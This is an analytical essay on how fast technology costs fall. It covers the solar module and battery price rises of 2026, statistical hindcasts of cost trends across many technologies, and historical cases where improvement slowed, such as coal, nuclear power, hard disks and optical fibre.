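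The most visible cause was silver, which manufacturers print as a paste in fine lines on each cell to collect the current. Free Malaysia Today's *Silver rally squeezes solar makers struggling with losses* (2026) cites BloombergNEF estimates that silver made up 3.4% of the cost of a panel in 2023, 14% in 2025 and 29% in January 2026. An ounce of silver cost $28 on average in 2024. The price reached a record $108 on 26 January 2026, according to pv magazine's *Silver price hits all time high of $108.17 an ounce* (2026).

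Manufacturers had reduced their use of silver from 11.2 milligrams per watt in 2024 to 8.96 in 2025, but this did little to offset the rise in its price. At these amounts, the silver in one watt cost about 1.0 cent in 2024 and 3.1 cents at the record price. The extra 2 cents are nearly a quarter of the November price per watt of a complete module.

Other estimates of silver's share are lower. Hanwei Wu of OPIS, which tracks commodity prices, put it at 16% to 17% of module costs in pv magazine's January article *Solar module prices lagging behind soaring silver costs*. Even at that share, silver had overtaken polysilicon as the largest single cost. It was still the largest in the cost breakdown in PV Tech's *What is dictating solar module price increases?* (2026), where polysilicon accounted for about 10%.

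By early February the price of silver had fallen more than 30% from its record, as pv magazine (2026) reported, but modules stayed at $0.117 per watt. Buyers were hurrying to purchase them before China stopped refunding exporters part of the value-added tax on solar products. According to Cheng (2026), in *China to scrap export tax rebates for solar energy products*, China cut the refund from 13% to 9% under a policy announced in November 2024 and ended it on 1 April 2026. TaiyangNews, in *China To Remove Solar Export Tax Rebates From April 1, 2026*, expected manufacturers to raise prices by around 9% to protect their margins.

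Demand then weakened. OPIS's *China Solar Module Forward Curve Enters Backwardation on Weak Outlook* (2026) reports that importers had stockpiled modules before the deadline. In China, new installations in May were 54% lower than in May 2024, according to Bernreuter Research's *Solar demand in China slightly recovers after slump in spring* (2026). SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) reports that the export price of one common module fell slightly to $0.1055 in early August. Manufacturers' costs were rising, but buyers had enough choice to refuse higher prices.

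Some of these prices were below cost. Chinese companies had built far more factories than the market needed, and by the end of July they were selling wafers, the thin slices of silicon that become cells, at a loss. *Weak demand sends Chinese solar wafer prices below production costs* (Casey, 2026) gives an average price of 0.80 yuan (12 US cents) for a common size. Polysilicon was selling for about 32,000 yuan a tonne. J.P. Morgan, cited in Xiao's *China's polysilicon market halts as industry enters wait-and-see phase for price rebalancing*, puts the full cost of the most expensive producers still needed at 50,000 to 55,000 yuan a tonne, including tax.

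Eight polysilicon producers pledged on 6 August to stop selling below a floor based on cost. Within about two weeks, the price of the same common wafer had risen 40% in a single week, to 1.12 yuan. Xiao (2026), in *PV wafer prices surge, up to 40% in weekly gain*, attributes the rise mainly to foreign cell makers buying ahead of possible US trade measures and to India's peak installation season. Module prices rose only 1.45% that week. By October the producers were also discussing a floor for modules, but pv magazine's *China solar module prices steady as proposed price floors meet skepticism* (2026) reports that the export price had not moved.

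When manufacturers are losing money, a low price is poor evidence of technical progress. The November 2025 price of $0.088 probably made solar technology look cheaper than it was, and some of the later rise brought the price closer to cost. The price war may also slow future progress. Wu says that the industry has cut research spending after two years of thin margins, and that many manufacturers put survival ahead of innovation.

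Expensive silver has had the opposite effect, because it gives manufacturers a strong reason to find a substitute. Miningmx's *Silver faces sixth annual deficit despite weaker solar demand* (2026) reports that the solar industry's use of silver is expected to fall 21% this year. Longi, Jinko and Aiko, three large manufacturers, are replacing some of their silver with cheaper metals, mainly copper. But copper can corrode inside the cell. Customers usually want a warranty of 20 years or more, and nobody has been able to test the new cells for that long.

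Something similar happened in the mid-2000s, when expensive polysilicon made thinner wafers attractive. Manufacturers lost interest after polysilicon prices collapsed, partly because so many thin wafers were lost in production. The switch from silver to copper has already gone further than that. By January, before silver's price fell back, a customer that produces cells on a gigawatt scale had chosen a high-copper paste for commercial production.

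### Battery prices since 1991

Lithium-ion cells went on sale in 1991. By 2020, published estimates of how fast they were getting cheaper ranged from 8.8% to 29% a year, partly because researchers had mixed different types and sizes of product. In *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, Ziegler and Trancik (2020) combined 25 price series collected from the original sources. They found that the real price of cells had fallen by about 97% since 1991. Between 1992 and 2016 it fell by an average of 13% a year, and by 20% with each doubling of the cumulative market, the same learning rate as in Swanson's law. The decline was interrupted around 1995 and 2008.

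Lithium-ion cells cost about $78 per kilowatt-hour in 2024, in 2025 dollars. If prices fell at Epoch AI's average rate, a factor of 1.16 per year, cells would have cost roughly $10,000 per kilowatt-hour in 1991.

Since 2010 the most widely quoted figures have come from BloombergNEF's annual survey of battery packs. A pack combines many cells with a casing and electronics, so it costs more per kilowatt-hour than the cells alone. McKerracher (2025), in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, gives the average pack price as $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, both in 2025 dollars. That is a fall of 93%, or 16% a year.

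The December 2026 survey put the average price at $117. Kothari (2026), in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, reports that this was a 5% rise and only the second annual rise since 2010, after one in 2022. TGRT Haber's *Batarya fiyatlarında dört yıl sonra bir ilk! Düşüş dönemi sona erdi* (2026), a Turkish report on the survey, gives the 5% as the rise after inflation.

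Going from $108 to $117 looks like a rise of 8%, but the reported rise is 5% because each survey converts earlier prices into the dollars of its own year, which slightly raises the previous year's price. Dividing a survey's price by one plus its reported change gives the previous year's restated price. The prices in this table for 2023 to 2025 come from Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025).

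| Survey | Average pack price | Reported change | Previous year, restated | Previous year, as first published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $115 | −20% | about $144 | $139 |
| 2025 | $108 | −8% | about $117 | $115 |
| 2026 | $117 | +5% | about $111 | $108 |

The restated prices are 2% to 4% higher than the originals, which is about what inflation would produce, though BloombergNEF may also have revised some data. A series built from the headline figures understates every fall and overstates every rise. In 2026 dollars, the 2024 price was about $121, so packs were still about 3% cheaper after the rise than in 2024.

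Price comparisons need the same care about what is included. Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025) gives $117 per kilowatt-hour as the 2025 price of a complete storage installation for the grid. This is unrelated to the $117 for an average pack in 2026.

The decline had already slowed before 2026. According to the Czech news site iDNES.cz, the 2026 price was about a third lower than in 2020. That is a fall of 6% or 7% a year, compared with about 19% a year from 2010 to 2020. Even from 2020 to the low point in 2025, the price fell by only about 9% a year.

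### Cheaper chemistry and too many factories

Battery prices fell in the years before 2026 because manufacturers switched to a cheaper chemistry and Chinese companies built more factories than they needed.

The cheaper chemistry is lithium iron phosphate, or LFP. It contains no nickel or cobalt, unlike the nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) batteries it has been replacing. BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) puts the average LFP pack at $81 per kilowatt-hour and the average NMC pack at $128. With a gap of $47, each tenth of the market that switches from NMC to LFP lowers the average by about $4.70. The real fall in 2025 was about $9, so switching could explain all of it only if about a fifth of the market changed chemistry that year.

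Prices in the different parts of the market make that unlikely. Packs for electric cars became only 1% cheaper in 2025, even though much of the switching to LFP still had to happen in cars. Packs for stationary storage, used on the grid or in buildings, fell 45% to $70. Nearly all of those were LFP already, so chemistry can hardly explain the fall. China had far too many factories for this kind of cell. McKerracher estimates that it produced more than twice as much in 2025 as the whole world installed.

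BloombergNEF's public figures do not include the size of each part of the market, so the decline in the average price cannot be divided exactly between overcapacity and LFP. But the 45% fall in storage prices was about $57 per kilowatt-hour, which would account for the whole decline if storage made up a sixth of the batteries in the survey. Overcapacity therefore looks like the larger cause in 2025.

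McKerracher disputes that prices fell just because manufacturers accepted lower profits. Their margins dipped only slightly in the first half of 2025, and he attributes part of the fall in prices to innovation and greater efficiency. Prices in 2026 provide a partial test of his view. Demand for storage was higher than expected, some LFP cells became scarce, and the price of storage packs rose 23% to $89. In real terms, that reversed a little over a quarter of the previous year's fall. Taxes and materials also caused some of the rise, so perhaps a quarter of the fall at most was a temporary effect of the glut. The rest has lasted so far, which supports McKerracher.

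LFP protected battery prices from expensive metals. In 2022, when NMC was more common, a jump in metal prices directly raised battery prices. In 2025 cobalt rose sharply and lithium rose too, yet battery prices fell. But switching to LFP lowers the average price only once. At 2025 prices, a market that used only LFP would have had an average of $81, a quarter below the actual figure. A further decline would need cheaper LFP or another chemistry. Sodium-ion batteries are a candidate, but according to DonanımHaber's *Küresel batarya fiyatları 2026'da yükseldi* (2026), their cells cost $80 in China in 2026, while LFP cells averaged $58.

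### The slower rise in energy density

Batteries have also come to hold more energy for their size, which matters most in phones and vehicles. Ziegler and Trancik found that the price per unit of storage fell 13% a year, or 17% a year when they counted energy density as part of what the buyer gets. The difference implies that energy density rose about 5% a year (0.87 / 0.83 ≈ 1.05).

At that rate, density doubles in about 15 years. Over the 24 years from 1992 to 2016, it would have roughly tripled, while the price per kilowatt-hour fell to about a twenty-eighth of its 1992 level. Both trends come from the same product and largely the same companies.

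Ziegler and Trancik suggested that efforts to make batteries compact might have slowed the fall in price, and that batteries for stationary storage, where size and weight matter less, could become cheaper faster. Storage packs did become the cheapest kind in 2025, although the glut makes it hard to tell how far this supports their suggestion. The switch to LFP also fits it, because car makers use LFP mainly in shorter-range models, where a low price matters more than energy density.

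Energy density is the battery measure most like the best capability of an AI system, because it determines whether a battery can do a job at all. An electric aircraft can't fly if its batteries are too heavy, however cheap they are. The relevant precedent for new AI abilities is therefore the tripling in density, not the fall in price.

### Pause or end

BloombergNEF expects battery prices to fall again in 2027, to $112 according to iDNES.cz, as pressure from raw materials eases and LFP gains market share. Evelina Stoikou, who leads its research on battery supply chains, told Kothari that prices peaked early in 2026 and have fallen since. She thinks supply, demand and policy can move prices in the short term but typically don't change their direction over five or ten years. But she expects prices to fall more slowly than in the past.

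The forecast for 2027 deserves only moderate weight, since a year earlier BloombergNEF had predicted a 3% fall for 2026. The regional figures are better evidence that the technology is still improving, because prices should have stalled everywhere if it had stopped. Pack prices rose 16% in North America, mainly because of tariffs and more local production, and 2% in China. They fell 4% in Europe, which had easier access to Chinese batteries.

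More tax increases are coming. China lowered its refund on battery exports from 9% to 6% in April and will abolish it in January 2027 (Xiao, 2026, *China's Ministry of Finance to remove export tax rebates for solar PV*). It also plans to raise a consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries later that year. But a tax increase raises prices once and doesn't change how fast batteries improve. If batteries get 9% cheaper a year, losing a 9% refund cancels about one year of price declines.

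Buyers and sellers of solar modules expect prices to take longer to return to $0.088 per watt. In October, they were agreeing on prices of $0.105 to $0.106 per watt for modules to be shipped in 2027, almost the same as the current price. One reason is that the $0.088 price was the result of a glut, and manufacturers have to lower their costs before they can profitably sell at that price.

Slower growth in solar capacity could matter more than any of the events of 2026. Between 1975 and 2022, cumulative capacity doubled every two and a quarter years on average. With a 20% learning rate, that lowers prices by a little over 9% a year. If the next doublings take four years, prices would fall by only about 5% a year at the same learning rate. The drop in Chinese installations makes a slowdown more likely, though one weak year in one country isn't enough to establish it.

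Solar module and battery prices started falling again after every earlier interruption. Solar prices rose from 1988 to 1990 and from 2004 to 2007, and battery prices rose around 1995 and 2008 and in 2022. The causes in 2026 also resemble the earlier ones: a scarce material in solar, a shortage of cells in batteries, and taxes in both. This is therefore most likely a pause, after which prices will fall more slowly than before. However, the history is weaker evidence than it seems, because technologies that never recovered do not become famous precedents. Rising material costs could also become a more permanent problem if manufacturers fail to replace silver.

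The shortage of polysilicon held solar prices up for about four years in the middle of a long-term decline that lasted at least 47 years. If a shortage such as the current one in computer memory stopped AI prices from falling for as long, that alone would not show that their long-term decline had ended.

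## Statistical tests of improvement trends across many technologies

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute and the University of Oxford have studied how dependable trends like those in solar modules and batteries are across many technologies. They use a test called a *hindcast*, in which they take dozens of cost records, ignore everything after some past date, forecast the later costs and compare the forecasts with what happened. Doyne Farmer co-wrote most of the studies below, and several of them share data, so they don't independently confirm one another.

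### Six formulas and 62 technologies

Nagy and colleagues used their 62 technologies to compare six formulas, which differ in what the cost of a unit depends on.

| Formula | Cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright's law with a delay | Cumulative production one year earlier | Similar to Wright's law |
| Exponential trend in time | Years | Close behind, slightly worse over long horizons |
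| Goddard | Annual production | Worst over short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production | Worst over long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and years | Excluded because its forecasts were erratic |

For each technology, they repeatedly picked a past year, fitted the formulas to the data before it and forecast costs in the years after it. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the ratio between predicted and actual cost, so predicting twice the actual cost counts as the same size of error as predicting half of it. Wright's law predicts cost from production, so the test used the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have known.

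Even with that advantage, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the exponential trend in time. The difference in how fast their errors grew was borderline significant at the 5% level. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium, which all improved slowly, were among the easiest to forecast.

The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well but forecast badly, which is a typical sign of overfitting. With records this short, an extra variable tends to capture noise.

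### Why time predicts almost as well as production

In nearly all of the 62 records, cumulative production grew roughly exponentially, which makes Wright's law and an exponential trend in time coincide.

Lafond and colleagues add that cumulative production is much smoother than annual production, because one good or bad year changes a running total very little. If production grows about 10% a year, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates about 22% as much as that of annual production. When cumulative production follows a smooth exponential, knowing it provides almost the same information as knowing the date.

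They ran their own hindcasts on 51 technologies, again using the production levels that actually followed. Wright's law did slightly better than the trend over time at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. The two methods mostly made the same mistakes, so when one predicted too high a cost, the other usually did too.

The study of wartime production mentioned earlier, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022), separates the effects of experience and time better. American military output rose and then fell, so time, production and cumulative production were much less closely correlated than usual, according to INET Oxford, an economics research institute. The study attributes about half of the fall in costs to production experience and the rest to a separate trend over time. If the same split applied to a product whose cost falls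 12% a year, the cost would still fall by about 6% a year after cumulative production stopped growing. But a few years of wartime manufacturing may be a poor guide to solar modules, let alone to AI.

### How forecast errors grow

For planning, the size of the likely error matters as much as the forecast. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this error by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the forecast starts from the new, higher cost. Forecasts from the curves fitted by Nagy and colleagues instead return to the old trend line. Starting from the latest cost gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

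The forecast simply extends the latest cost at the average past rate. Its error has a variance of roughly

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where τ (tau) is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. (In the formulas at the start, m stood for the rate of decline.)

The τ term comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², so their total variance after τ years is τK². This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate of improvement exactly.

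The τ²/m term comes from not knowing that rate. The estimated rate is an average of m noisy yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the estimated rate by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². With 33 yearly changes and a ten-year horizon, future shocks contribute 10 and the uncertain rate contributes 3. With only five yearly changes, the uncertain rate contributes 20. The uncertain rate is the larger source of error whenever the forecast horizon is longer than the record.

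Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. They attribute the excess to autocorrelation, a tendency for unusually good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones, which they represent with an added parameter, θ (theta). They set θ to 0.63 because that value made the predicted errors match the actual ones, although the estimates from individual technologies' records averaged only 0.25. The width of their forecast ranges is therefore partly fitted to the errors it is meant to predict. Still, one value of θ worked for nearly all horizons from one to 20 years, which gives the model some support.

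They also found that longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to 16 yearly changes, the longest record they report in detail. If rates of improvement often changed, older data would have made the forecasts worse, so this finding is probably the best evidence in these studies that improvement tends to continue at a steady rate. However, forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to be too optimistic, although there were fewer of them.

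### A 20-year forecast for solar modules

In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond estimated μ at −0.10 and K at 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. With autocorrelation, the variance of the error becomes

K² / (1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)]

A forecast for 2033, 20 years ahead, then works out as follows, in 2013 dollars:

1. The central estimate is 0.82 × exp(−0.10 × 20), or about $0.11 per watt.
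2. τ + τ²/m is 20 + 400/33, or 32.1. Autocorrelation raises this to 59.3.
3. Multiplying by K², which is 0.0225, gives a variance of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 1.16.
4. The 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction. That means dividing and multiplying the central estimate by 9.6, which gives about $0.01 to $1.07.
5. For the price to end no lower than it began, its logarithm would have to be 2.0 above the central estimate, or 1.73 standard deviations. The chance of that is about 4%.

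The same calculation for earlier years allows a comparison with actual prices.

| Year | Central estimate | 95% range | Chance of no fall since 2013 | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.26 | 8% | About $0.23 |
| 2026 | $0.22 | $0.04–1.21 | 7% | $0.07–0.08 (Chinese exports) |
| 2033 | $0.11 | $0.01–1.07 | 4% | – |

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) gives the 2023 price as $260 per kilowatt in 2020 dollars. For 2026, the only price available is the Chinese export price of $0.106 in November, converted to 2013 dollars. The cheapest modules have already fallen below the central estimate for 2033, though the export price excludes more expensive protected markets and so is not strictly comparable with the earlier series.

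Both prices lie well within the forecast ranges, but this is an easy test to pass, because a price 50% higher than in 2013 would also have been within the range for 2023 or very near its edge. The thousands of pooled forecasts are much better evidence for the method than its success with solar.

The 4% estimate for the chance of no fall is also uncertain. Without autocorrelation, it would be about 1%. Lafond and colleagues use a longer solar record that ends later, and a weaker autocorrelation of 0.19. Their version of Wright's law gives a chance of about 0.5% over 20 years, but only if cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate, which would multiply production by about 580 over that period.

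In an earlier forecast, based on data through 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from home solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. They expected industrial-scale solar to cost about a third less, which implies 4 cents and a range of 2 to 8. BloombergNEF's figure for a typical solar farm at the start of the decade was a little over 6 cents. The forecast was somewhat optimistic, though inflation since 2009 accounts for part of the gap.

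The large energy-economy models that inform climate policy did much worse. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 of their projections. The projected cost of installing complete solar systems fell by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and by less than 6% a year in every projection. The actual cost fell 15% a year. Many such models set a minimum price for solar, and actual prices have repeatedly fallen below those minimums.

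Extrapolation has also done better than expert judgement. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) made forecasts from various past years for six energy technologies and checked them against 2019 costs. Forecasts based on Wright's law and on the exponential trend in time were generally closer than the experts' forecasts. Yet every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think new policies and market changes had probably altered the energy sector. These errors run in the opposite direction from the long-range errors that Farmer and Lafond found.

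### Which technologies are in the data

Nagy and colleagues included every record they could find that used the same unit throughout and had at least ten consecutive years of figures for both cost and production. Such records exist mainly for products that somebody thought worth tracking for a decade, so products that failed early are missing.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. They chose using the complete records, which a forecaster partway through would not have had. A technology that became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten would probably have been removed, even though such cases matter for estimating how long improvement lasts. Some changes of trend remain in the data and increase the measured errors, but the results probably still make improvement look more persistent than it is.

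Way and colleagues write that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Yet about 80% of the 66 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's original dataset were improving. Both can be true only if the dataset has a far higher share of improving technologies than technology in general. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated their analysis on random halves of the data, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because both halves come from the same unrepresentative sample.

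The 53 remaining technologies are also mostly chemicals and metals, which make up 39 of them, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972. Only five technologies became cheaper by 30% or more a year: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The other 48 all became cheaper by less than 12% a year. The five fast ones are the most relevant to AI, but they are a very small sample for a statistical test.

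Most records are short, often with only 15 or 20 yearly figures. Only nine are long enough to check a forecast 20 years ahead, and only six cover more than 30 years. Longer records also allow many more forecasts, so one 79-year series on American milk accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391 tested. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall result. The studies therefore test forecasts over five or ten years quite thoroughly but provide little evidence about trends lasting 40 or 50 years.

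### Why the models cannot say when a trend will end

All these forecasts assume that costs will keep following the same process. The ranges allow for an unknown rate of improvement and for future shocks, but not for an end to improvement. If two technologies had similar past records, the formula would give them the same range even if one was about to reach a physical limit and the other had decades of progress left.

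The 95% range of the solar forecast tells us little about whether improvement will stop. If all improvement had stopped in 2013 and the price had stayed at $0.82 until 2033, the price would still be inside the range, even though the model assumes that improvement never stops. Nor is the 4% chance of no fall in price the chance that improvement will end. If prices had fallen at the usual rate for eight years and then levelled off for good, they would be at $0.37 in 2033, and the forecast would count as a success even though improvement had ended early.

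More elaborate methods have not solved this problem. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes tests in which other models, including one borrowed from the ecology of competing species, predicted better than Moore's law. But some of these tests cover very few years. In one, researchers fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014 and checked it against only the next four years. S-curves, which start exponentially and then level off, do include an end to improvement. In *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling* (2024), Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues examine several recent models of energy technologies, including S-curves, and warn that overfitting, selective data and arbitrary assumptions make some of their conclusions unreliable.

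Splitting a cost into its parts can show where a slowdown would come from. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, points out that components may become cheaper through different mechanisms, which a single curve for the whole product hides. Baumgärtner and Farmer apply the idea to wind and solar power. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen in almost three decades. If both trends continue, wind power will approach a cost floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour and still cost about $43 in 2050. A curve fitted to the total cost would miss the floor for a long time, because the early data mostly reflect the falling turbine price.

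For solar power, by contrast, Baumgärtner and Farmer find that costs other than the module's have fallen about as fast as the cost of the module, at roughly 12% a year. This is more encouraging than the 2016 view that installation costs had limited room to fall. They see no floor in the data and expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. They attribute the contrast with wind power to size. Turbines became cheaper largely by getting bigger, which also made them harder to install, while solar panels stayed much the same size.

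Even so, the $8 forecast extends an exponential trend in time. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that, at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all of the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth in production has to slow before then. With plausible slower growth, Wright's law gives $12 to $15 for 2050. The two formulas disagree here, and nobody yet knows which is right, but the disagreement is small compared with the other uncertainties in the forecast.

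The formula for forecast errors gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to forecast AI prices, which have been recorded for only a few years. With four yearly changes (m) and a 20-year horizon (τ), τ + τ²/m is 120, and correcting for estimating K from so few figures triples it to 360. For solar's 33 changes, the corrected figure is about 34, before adjusting for autocorrelation. The width of the forecast range depends on the square root of this figure, so AI's range would be more than three times as wide as solar's on a logarithmic scale, even if its prices were no more volatile. They probably are more volatile, because technologies that improved faster in Farmer and Lafond's data also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing, the fastest, became 57% cheaper a year, and its yearly shocks were more than five times as large as those of solar modules. AI prices have been falling by about 90% a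 year, faster than anything in the data.

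## Technologies whose improvement slowed or stopped

Choosing precedents such as chips, solar modules and batteries because they succeeded creates *survivorship bias*, which makes long periods of improvement look more common than they are. Suppose 100 technologies start improving in the same year, and each has a 4% chance of stopping in any given year. Half stop within 17 years, and the average technology improves for 25. About 20 keep improving for 40 years or more. Someone who had heard only of those 20 would conclude that technologies normally improve for at least 40 years.

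IEEE Spectrum's *Moore's Curse* reports that most gains in energy, materials and transport were between 1.5% and 3% a year, much slower than in the famous examples. American corn yields have grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and the efficiency of steam turbogenerators grew by about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century. Some of these technologies improved for as long as chips have, but a century of growth at 1.5% a year multiplies performance by only 4.4.

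The six technologies below all improved a great deal before their progress slowed, stopped or reversed. They were also chosen for their outcome, in this case because they stalled, so they show how improvement ends but not how often it does.

### Coal power and its intended successor

Coal has historically supplied about half of American electricity. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of a kilowatt-hour from coal between 1882 and 2006. The cost fell by 90% from 1902 to 1970, from about 30 cents to 3 cents in 2006 dollars. By 2006 it had risen to 4.8 cents.

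More than half of the fall came from better thermal efficiency, the share of the coal's energy that a plant turns into electricity. The earliest plants converted less than 3%. The American average reached 32% to 34% around 1960 and stayed there. The steam cycle of a typical plant has a theoretical maximum of about 46%, and losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment leave about 70% of that, or 32%. Hotter steam at higher pressure would have brought smaller and smaller gains. Higher efficiency was still possible, since some American plants reached 40% in the 1960s and the averages in Europe and Japan kept rising. American utilities apparently stopped at the point where making a plant more efficient would have added more to its construction cost than it saved in coal.

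Costs kept falling for another decade after efficiency levelled off. Then fuel costs rose by 70% between 1970 and 1974, partly because of the 1973 oil embargo, and construction costs doubled between 1970 and 1987. New pollution rules explain some of the rise in construction costs, but sulphur scrubbers and cooling towers added only about 15% and 6% to the cost of a plant, so the equipment alone cannot explain the doubling. McNerney and colleagues consider the causes only partly understood.

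Nuclear power was expected to replace coal. Lang (2017) finds that reactor construction costs in seven countries fell rapidly until the late 1960s and 1970s, then rose rapidly. Lang calculates that nuclear power could cost about a tenth of what it does if the early rates had continued until 2015. That calculation is itself an argument from precedent, because it assumes that a short early trend would have lasted several more decades.

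In the United States, nuclear construction costs rose steeply as more plants were built. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) fitted Wright's law to 107 American plants and found a learning rate of −115%, meaning costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. An average across designs could hide savings from building the same plant repeatedly, so the paper also examined four standard designs separately. Costs rose in all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest.

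Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the cost increase for one common reactor design between 1976 and 1987. AEI, a Washington think tank, says the best-documented cause is safety rules that changed during construction. It cites a count showing that the number of official guides to reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978.

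Researchers disagree about how widespread the rise in nuclear construction costs was. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* presents a study of 349 reactors in seven countries as evidence against the common view that costs rose. In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) criticise the study for its selective use of favourable data and its reliance on overnight costs, which exclude interest paid during construction.

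*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) also uses overnight costs. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, these rose about tenfold in the United States and at least doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have been fairly stable since. Counting interest would probably widen the gap, because China builds a reactor in five to six years, about half the time France or the United States needs. Much the same technology became cheaper in China and more expensive in the other two countries, so a physical limit probably did not end the early improvement.

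### Airliners, hard disks, optical fibre and DNA sequencing

Intercontinental travel sped up from about 35 kilometres per hour on the ocean liners of 1900 to 885 in the Boeing 707 of 1958, according to IEEE Spectrum. Today's Boeing 787 is only a few percent faster than the 707. Air resistance rises steeply near the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 kilometres per hour at cruising height, so flying faster takes much more fuel. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was too expensive to run on more than a few routes. Airliners stopped getting faster because few passengers would pay for more speed, even though engineers knew how to build faster planes.

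Hard disks store data as magnetised spots on spinning platters. According to SNIA (2025), a storage industry association, the first one, from 1956, held about 2,000 bits per square inch. By 2003, density had risen about 30 million-fold, to about 60 billion bits per square inch. Over the next 22 years, it rose only about 20-fold.

Growth slowed in the 2000s because three requirements came into conflict. Smaller bits need smaller magnetic grains. Very small grains lose their magnetisation to ordinary heat unless engineers make them from a material that is harder to magnetise, but then the disk's write head is too weak to record on them. Western Digital's *The HAMR Future* describes a solution called heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a laser briefly heats each spot as it is written to make it easier to magnetise.

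While density barely grew, manufacturers increased capacity by fitting up to ten platters into a drive, Tom's Hardware reported. Tom's Hardware's *Western Digital details 14-platter 3.5-inch HAMR HDD designs with 140 TB* describes plans for 14. Each extra platter adds to the cost of a drive, so adding platters lowers the price of storage much less than raising density did. SNIA's roadmap shows density rising from 4 trillion bits per square inch in 2028 to 10 trillion in 2040. At that rate, density would double about every nine years, compared with slightly less than every two years, on average, before 2003.

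Optical fibre carries data as pulses of light. One fibre carried 44.7 million bits per second in the first commercial system of 1977 and about 70 trillion in 2016, according to the engineer Peter Winzer's review of the technology's first 50 years. This 1.6-million-fold increase averaged 44% a year, the same rate as for hard disks up to 2003.

Fibre is now close to the Shannon limit, the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry information reliably. For a strong signal,

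capacity ≈ bandwidth × log₂(signal-to-noise ratio)

Doubling the capacity at the same bandwidth therefore means squaring the signal-to-noise ratio. In Winzer's example, a typical ratio of 25 decibels, or about 316 to 1, would have to rise to 100,000 to 1. Using brighter light does not work, because strong light distorts its own signal in the glass. Achieving the increase with clearer fibre would require a loss of only 0.0005 decibels per kilometre, and the best fibres lose almost 0.15.

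By 2019, after 40 years of growth, the increase in optical fibre capacity appeared to be slowing, according to *Capacity increases obtained extending the transmission bandwidth in optical communication systems* (2019). If capacity had kept growing by 44% a year, a commercial fibre would have carried about 1,300 trillion bits per second in 2024. The record that year for ordinary fibre already in the ground was 202 trillion, set in an experiment that used extra bands of wavelengths (*Record 202.3 Tb/s Transmission over Field-Deployed Fibre using 15.6 THz S+C+L-Bands*, 2024).

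The cost of sequencing a human genome fell faster than any of these measures improved. It went from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes figures from the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Nearly all of the drop had happened by 2015, when the cost was close to $1,000. Many analysts blame the slowdown on weak competition, because one company, Illumina, made most of the machines.

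The long decline in the cost of sequencing a human genome resumed after rivals entered the market in 2022. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) launched supplies that cut the cost to $60. NHGRI's figure includes labour and the cost of the machines, which manufacturers' figures typically leave out, so the cost has probably fallen less than eightfold since 2022.

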